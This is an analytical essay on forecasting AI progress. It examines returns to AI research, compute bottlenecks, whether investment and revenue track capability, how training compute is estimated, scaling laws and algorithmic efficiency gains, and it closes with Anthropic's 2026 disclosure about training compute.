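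Later estimates have not settled the matter. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, present ranges for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that again fall on both sides of 1, and they stress that the data on inputs and outputs are imperfect. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for shortages of computing power and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses 1.25 but allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in its equivalent of β. These figures look more consistent than independent estimates would, since *GATE* took its value from Erdil and co-authors, and Ho worked on two of the papers.

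In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, a shortcut that works when growth is steady. They assume that both triple every year, which gives r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they collect vary widely. The last column here gives r for each estimate, still assuming that effort triples.

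| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The shortcut may flatter the returns. Erdil and co-authors found that dividing one growth rate by the other probably overstated them substantially in chess.

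If the tripling figures are roughly right, ideas in AI are getting harder to find very quickly by Bloom and colleagues' measure. Efficiency grows at a constant rate while effort triples each year, so research productivity falls by two-thirds a year, compared with 7% for chips. Part of this gap exists because AI improves faster, but the gap remains when measured per doubling of the technology. Each doubling required about 14% more effort than the last for chips, and requires about 100% more for AI. AI has kept improving quickly because companies have increased their effort faster than any chip maker did. A forecast that extends the trend in algorithmic efficiency therefore assumes that this growth in effort will continue.

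### Researchers or computing power?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that did not end up in a product. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) therefore replaces the single S with a function F(K, L) of research compute K and labour L.

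The answer then depends on how well research equipment and research labour can replace each other. Growiec and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.7 to 0.8 across the US economy, and a value below 1 means that each is a poor replacement for the other. If the elasticity is 0.75, the two inputs have equal weight, and equipment is held fixed, a hundred times as many researchers would raise total research effort only about 4.5-fold, and no number of researchers could raise it more than eightfold. Nobody knows whether AI research works this way. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in relative prices at AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give some teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would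 progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Leaving compute out also distorts r. Suppose a lab doubles its staff and increases its compute 3.3-fold each year, spending a third of its budget on staff and the rest on compute. Weighting each input's growth by its share of spending, as Cunningham and colleagues do, research effort grows about 2.8-fold. If algorithmic efficiency triples, r is about 1.1. An analyst who counted only staff would get 1.6 and might expect an acceleration, though the estimate that includes compute gives little reason to expect one.

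Spending is also hard to convert into research effort. Compute prices fall rapidly while wages don't, so no standard price index suits AI research. If a lab triples its budget, splits it equally between staff and compute, and sees wages rise 10% while compute gets 30% cheaper, its real effort grows about 3.4-fold. Deflating by wages alone, as Bloom and colleagues did for other industries, would give 2.7-fold.

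The output measures also depend on compute. Analysts usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that compute grew rapidly throughout the period the estimates cover, so some gains credited to better software may have depended on bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more compute. In this example, an r estimated while T was growing would look favorable but would no longer be a reliable guide once T stopped growing.

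It isn't clear whether to measure efficiency in training models or in running them. Existing estimates of r use the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on the compute each one uses while working. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that nobody knows how similar the returns are for the two kinds of efficiency.

### When AI systems do the research

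In practice AI does part of the research, and the question is how strongly each improvement in the models feeds into the next. Cunningham and colleagues split this loop into three steps. More research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, with a return of about 1. Higher efficiency raises capability, by about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain, or 15 points for a tenfold gain. More capable models then add to research effort. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if the product of the three is above 1:

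1 × 6.5 × (gain in research effort per index point) > 1

The last term must therefore exceed about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, which works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, even though the survey figure is very likely too high. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, so the loop may strengthen.

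The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests because it depends on r. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below 9%. If effort has lately grown much faster than threefold, r is lower and the threshold rises again. There is some sign of this faster growth, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, because it cannot exceed 100%, and the increase alone doesn't show how much research AI was doing by the end.

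An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers make one of them a hundred times more efficient. Total compute falls by only about half, and further work on the same process saves almost nothing. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other process too, so a year of rapid gains wouldn't establish that the loop sustains itself.

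Headcount is a poor indicator of research effort in AI. Published figures usually cover all employees, including sales staff. Counting only researchers is difficult too, because a definition that is too narrow leaves out neighbouring fields that contribute to progress, while one that is too broad includes people who don't contribute. The problem gets worse once AI systems do a substantial part of the work, because a lab could then freeze hiring and still double its research effort by running more or better models. In a forecast based on headcount, that would look like a sudden rise in human productivity. Headcount can also overstate research effort if a lab hires hundreds of people who then wait for chips to run their experiments.

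A better indicator would be the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI systems as researchers. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the gain in research effort per index point equals this share multiplied by γ, which measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Reaching the 15% threshold would then take about half of all R&D spending if γ is 0.3, and practically all of it if γ is 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on the share at any lab.

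## Does investment tell us how capable AI is becoming?

Investment comes first in the chain from money to economic effect, and it is easy to observe because listed companies must report what they spend. The best-known figure is capital expenditure, or capex, which covers long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Tom's Hardware put the 2025 total for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at about $410 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the four companies' spending plans for 2026, which grew during the year.

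| Company | 2026 plan as of January | 2026 plan as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The investment total depends on which companies one counts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts it at up to $828 billion for five companies.

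AI developers also raise money from private investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had $131 billion on hand. One round in late May brought in $65 billion. Money that a lab hasn't spent can't have improved its current models, so funding rounds are evidence only of what the lab will be able to buy later.

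Reported losses don't measure a lab's effort either. Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026 under standard accounting rules. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains that most of this loss came from revaluing convertible notes, and that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

### From capital spending to a trained model

*AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) points out that some capital spending goes to data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems rather than to new computing power. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a new data centre.

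Much of the compute that companies buy doesn't go to frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics, among other uses.

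The labs then divide their budgets between research and serving customers. Epoch AI has broken down the costs of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures are the least certain because they rely on press reports of the company's projections.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
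| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |

OpenAI put only about a tenth of its 2024 research and training compute into final training runs, and the share is also low at two other developers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate it at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. They generally estimated each model's training cost by multiplying the chip-hours it would have needed by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because a single model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of its training total and could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

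Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers. By these estimates, final training runs made up about 7% of the total. The underlying figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread its research costs across years.

Total spending is only weakly tied to the next model, because final training runs probably use a small share of the world's AI compute. Of every $100 worth of that compute, the five leading labs use less than $50. If they all devoted half of their compute to research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025, and put a tenth of that half into final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs would get less than $2.50. A lab could therefore double its largest training run with no visible effect on world spending,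 which could itself double because more people use chatbots.

A lab's spending and the size of its training runs can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025.

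Experiments still matter, because they are how labs find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

If a lab kept the same compute budget and researchers but raised the share of compute going to research from 40% to 60%, its software would improve 20% faster in this model. Its total spending would be the same, so to see the change, an outsider would need the kind of figures on compute allocation that Anthropic has proposed publishing.

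The amount of compute a dollar buys also changes from year to year. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the price of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so a fixed budget could buy 43% more each year. In early 2026 the price rose by 30% in four months, so the same budget bought 23% less. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another, and Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium.

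### Meta and Anthropic compared

Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. If it continued at that pace, Meta would outspend it by about 145 to 1 over the year. Yet in November 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's Muse Wonder only 44. (Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which that score doesn't cover.)

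Much of the spending gap comes from accounting. Meta owns most of its data centres, while Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute and records the rent as an operating cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead compares how much compute the labs use, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. In December 2025 Anthropic used about 1.2 million and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's frontier AI division, used about 1.0 million. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that Meta's lab may have used more. Meta uses many of its other chips to select the ads and posts that people see on its platforms.

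Two labs with similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025 therefore had models of very different quality a year later. Anthropic's compute may have grown faster in the meantime. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But better algorithms and data and more effective researchers could also produce the gap, and total spending doesn't measure any of them.

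Investment can also produce the planned machines without the promised capability. In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build parallel computers that would reason by logical inference and understand ordinary language. The New York Times reported in June 1992 that the project had cost more than $400 million and missed many of its goals. The project's researchers built working parallel computers, but these never handled language as well as promised, and cheaper general-purpose computers eventually overtook the specialised hardware. An observer could not have predicted this from the budget alone. Unlike the Fifth Generation project, today's AI companies already have customers paying billions of dollars for their models.

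### What revenue measures

Anthropic's revenue was nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion that quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model to do well on a test, but if companies pay more for AI, they are probably getting more use from it. Competition from freely available models tends to keep prices below what the work is worth, so revenue is more likely to understate the value of AI than to exaggerate it. Revenue also pays for more compute, which helps developers build the next models.

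Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Todd pointed out that the overall rate would rise even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sped up, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total.

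For example, suppose that each year one company triples its revenue, starting from $9 billion, and another grows tenfold, starting from $1 billion. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Todd therefore asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold once it was the larger company, or slow to OpenAI's rate.

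The acceleration lasted into the summer. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the two companies' combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, close to Todd's eightfold pace. By then Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. Epoch AI had shown early in the year that this could happen by mid-2026 if growth rates held, though it called such extrapolation aggressive.

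Growth then slowed. Anthropic's quarterly revenue multiplied by 2.5 between the first and second quarters but rose only 46% in the third, about the same as OpenAI's. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

Combined revenue would have to reach an annual rate of $240 billion by the end of December to grow eightfold during 2026. With OpenAI at $50 billion, Anthropic would need $190 billion, but its annualised third-quarter revenue is only $68 billion. Even matching 2025's 4.7-fold growth would require about $90 billion from Anthropic, which is possible. The evidence so far favours Todd's less dramatic answer, that Anthropic's growth is slowing towards OpenAI's rate, although one quarter is weak evidence.

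Slower revenue growth at one company doesn't mean that AI is improving more slowly. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker quarter partly to customers' dislike of some of its recent models and the strength of OpenAI's model, Astra. If a lab loses customers to a competitor's improved model, an advance in AI capability has reduced its revenue.

Price cuts can also hide progress. If a developer halves the price of a task and customers buy twice as many, AI does twice the work for the same revenue. Unreleased models earn nothing from customers. OpenAI posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts in October, during the two months when its annualised revenue was flat.

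Adoption can raise revenue without any new capability. You and Bye expect that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow, because more people and firms would adopt them. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before, so new sign-ups can't explain all of the growth. But these customers may be spending more because the models got better, or because they are still finding uses for abilities the models already had.

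Revenue comparisons between companies also depend on their accounting. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. If customers spend $100 this way, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and counts the cloud company's share as a cost. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only $20, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

### What money signals in advance

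Spending plans are good evidence of what companies and investors expect. Between January and October 2026, the four largest spenders raised their planned spending by about $90 billion, and they would hardly have done so unless they expected strong demand for AI. Investors were less sure, and their fears about the spending helped cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed in the United States. Both companies and investors were judging future profits, which depend on prices and competition as well as on how capable the models become.

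Investment is more useful for forecasting how much computing capacity labs will have in one to three years. Anthropic's prospectus listed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity, and the company can't cancel contracts worth 70% of that total. OpenAI expects its data centres to draw more than 10 gigawatts of power in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI (2026) tracks the construction of large data centres through satellite images and permits, so analysts can check whether companies are building what they planned.

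Forecasts of capital spending can be very accurate over short periods. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that large technology companies would make $155.1 billion of capital investments in the first quarter, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) later put the actual figure at $156.1 billion. Longer forecasts depend on whether suppliers deliver. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late providing capacity. Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, based on Anthropic's expansion, that a shortage of money is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier compute growth, so analysts should watch deliveries of chips and power as closely as funding rounds.

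Forecasters also have to convert total spending into compute for frontier labs. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The four companies' capital spending is growing more slowly, by about 1.8-fold in 2026. Leading labs' compute can grow even faster than the world's if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI illustrates this with a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the industry can add capacity.

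## How well does training compute predict capability?

Training compute, measured in FLOP, should track capability more closely than a lab's total spending, because it excludes chips used to serve customers and test ideas. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy for capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on regulation, described models as becoming more capable through ever larger training runs. That fairly describes the years before 2024, but some of the best models since then have used less training compute than weaker ones.

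### Estimating training compute

Developers rarely publish training compute, so analysts estimate it. One method uses the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

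The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its 2024 model, for both methods to be tried. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first method gives 6 × 4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At the roughly 40% utilisation Meta reported, the second method gives 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The estimates differ by about 16%, which is a small error in this field.

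Both methods can give misleading results. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should include only those. Chips can also do 8-bit arithmetic at least twice as fast as 16-bit, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations may be much cheaper for one lab than for another.

### What scaling laws predict

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that pretraining loss fell smoothly and predictably as models, datasets and compute grew, and they recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised that advice in 2022. They found that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, and they fitted this equation:

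L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is pretraining loss. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third is the penalty for having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. (A 2024 re-analysis found that these values fit the original data poorly, so the results below are only approximate.)

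DeepMind tested the idea with two models that used similar amounts of training compute. It trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, on 1.4 trillion.

| | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla also did better on most of DeepMind's tests. So even in 2022, training compute predicted how good a model would be only if the developer had split it sensibly between parameters and data.

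With the best split, the equation implies that each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above E. Chinchilla's loss, for example, would fall from 1.94 to about 1.86. Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on more text than the best split calls for, giving up some capability per FLOP of training because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

These laws can forecast loss accurately. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But the equation has no term for data quality, reinforcement learning or the compute the model uses to answer. It also doesn't predict which tasks a model with a given loss can do.

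David Owen of Epoch AI tested that last step in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, his forecasts of the average score on a large collection of tasks were off by an average of 6 percentage points, compared with 18 points for individual tasks. Ho and colleagues note that one reason forecasting can be hard is that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. While a model is still on the flat early part, its results are little help in predicting when the steep part will begin.

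### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI reported in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It estimates that training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year, which is at the lower end of the range reported in 2024.

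Part of this growth comes from training runs getting 1.4 times longer each year, a trend Epoch AI expects to stop in about 2027. If everything else stayed the same, growth would then slow from fourfold to about 2.9-fold a year.

Extending the series through 2026 is difficult because compute estimates are missing for many closed models. Total spending on compute is a poor substitute because it includes serving customers and running experiments as well as training. One analysis found that this spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

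### How researchers measure better algorithms

If one model needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and a model trained a year later matches its capability with 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, algorithmic efficiency has improved fourfold. The gain may come from better network design, training procedures or data.

The older standard estimate, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to fit a scaling law that also accounted for year of publication. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold reduction per year (1.8- to 5.3-fold).

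*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the gain at about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. Ho and colleagues describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The older figure is based on pretraining loss, while the newer one uses a capability score estimated from many benchmarks, so it also reflects improvements made after pretraining. The newer figure depends on estimates of how much compute each model used, which can be badly wrong for closed models.

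Researchers can avoid that problem by training the models themselves. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. Because the training data differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiment excludes recipes and data that labs have kept secret, and Grok 4 used about fifty million times as much compute as the models in the experiment.

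Model size matters a great deal. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution. These experiments, together with results from other papers, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year.

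Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the network design that nearly all large language models use. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grows with compute, because the transformer's loss falls faster with scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the LSTM's loss falls as C<sup>−0.050</sup> and the transformer's as C<sup>−0.055</sup>. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs C<sup>1.1</sup>, so the efficiency gain is C<sup>0.1</sup>. A thousandfold increase in compute then doubles the gain, even though nobody has improved the algorithm.

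### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, effective compute grows 24-fold.

After three years, the lower estimate compounds to a 1,700-fold increase and the higher one to a 14,000-fold increase. But capability indices tend to rise by a similar amount for each tenfold increase, so on such an index the higher estimate implies only about 28% faster progress.

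The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress. Gains from algorithms and compute multiply, so comparing their logarithms shows what relative growth rates such shares require.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share due to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 44% |
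| 4-fold | 6-fold | 24-fold | 56% |
| 4-fold | 10-fold | 40-fold | 62% |
| 1.8-fold | 10-fold | 18-fold | 80% |

The 60% guess is easy to reconcile with fourfold growth in compute. An 80% share is not, because efficiency would have to improve about 250-fold a year. It becomes plausible only if training compute has been growing much more slowly at the labs that lead. (The post also counts spending on data as a separate source of progress, which this calculation ignores.)

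The split between compute and algorithms is also partly a matter of convention if algorithms work better at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example. A company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new algorithms with only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the old ones could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the new algorithms would look only 2.5 times as efficient.

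Effective compute grew tenfold in either case. An analyst can attribute a factor of 3 to compute and 3.3 to algorithms, or 4 to compute and 2.5 to algorithms, depending on whether the benefit of running the new algorithms at a larger scale counts as algorithmic progress or as compute. The choice hardly matters for a forecaster who expects compute to keep growing, but it matters a lot for someone asking how fast AI would improve if chips were fixed, because only the 2.5-fold gain would then be available. Davidson thinks the resulting bias is small if companies measure their progress every few months, since compute grows little in that time. The bias is clearly large over the 11 years that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

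### Why the link has loosened

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, although more pretraining compute still helps. Reinforcement learning is the most important of these techniques. The compute it uses counts towards training compute, but early on it produced far more capability per FLOP than further pretraining would have.

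The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures on its training compute. It used about 2.7 million chip-hours to pretrain its V3 model, then about 100,000 more on reinforcement learning to produce an experimental model called R1-Zero. The second stage added less than 4% to the chip-hours, but the share of problems the model solved in AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Someone forecasting from total compute would have expected almost no change.

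Reinforcement learning also probably explains much of the speed-up that Epoch AI found in its index starting in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged. If effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year, and the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a 90% speed-up would require effective compute to grow 112-fold a year. With efficiency still improving threefold a year, training compute would have had to grow 37-fold a year. The estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 imply much slower growth.

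Inference compute weakens the link further because training compute doesn't include it. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, solved 74% of AIME math problems with one attempt at each. The same trained model scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when OpenAI used a scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts. An estimate of training compute therefore can't predict a score unless the analyst also knows how much inference compute the test allowed.

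Developers can also save training compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on examples from its R1 model, and the resulting model solved 73% of the AIME problems. The same starting model solved only 47% after large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's examples. The usual count for the distilled model leaves out the compute used to train R1, so it can greatly understate the compute that the model's performance depended on.

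OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show how large these effects can be. GPT-5 came out less than six months after GPT-4.5 and probably had a smaller final training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* scores GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The frontier had been rising by about 0.55 a year on this scale, so the difference equals about a year of progress. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting these scores into time horizons implies that GPT-5 should manage tasks nearly eight times as long as GPT-4.5 can.

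Part of the difference comes from inference compute, because GPT-5's score was measured at a high reasoning setting. The comparison also doesn't rule out gains from a larger training run. If OpenAI had applied GPT-5's later training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, the result might have been even better, though slower and more expensive to use.

### How much compute Claude needed

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Several laws use that threshold to define frontier models. Some of the models below it advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less compute than the threshold. Public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

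If Epoch AI's compute figure for Grok 4 is roughly right, Anthropic built better models in 2026 with less than a fifth of the compute xAI used the year before. Even if that figure were double the true value, the Claude models would have used less than half as much. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and says that pretraining loss now reflects capability much better than total training compute does.

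The statement covers most of the models released in 2026, so some may have used more compute, and it doesn't cover models that Anthropic had kept internal. The totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish, who is also at Anthropic, confirmed this on X.

Vladimir Nesov, a forum user who has published detailed estimates of AI models' compute, replied that the wording allows the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, to be exceptions. His guess matters because Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's strongest public model at the time. Nesov thinks some of the smaller Opus models fell below the line. It is also uncertain whether the operations were 8-bit or 16-bit.

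Nesov's own estimate for the Opus 4 models shows how outsiders can go wrong. Nesov inferred the models' size from their prices and probable profit margins, then assumed a ratio of training tokens to active parameters.

| | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Training compute (6 × N × D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disclosure | 650 billion | 120 | 78 trillion | 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
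| After the disclosure | 450 billion | 60 | 27 trillion | 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

Reducing the model size by less than a third and halving the ratio cut the estimate to about a quarter of its original value. Size enters the calculation twice because a larger model also gets more training text. Both estimates fit the public prices, but those depend just as much on how efficiently Anthropic runs its chips, so Nesov could not have told from price alone which estimate was right.

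Such errors also distort estimates of algorithmic progress. If recent models used less compute than analysts assumed, they reached their scores more efficiently than the published estimates imply. Correcting the compute figures would therefore tend to raise the estimated yearly efficiency gain and lower the estimated growth in training compute. Both changes would make the 80% share in *My picture of the present in AI* more plausible.

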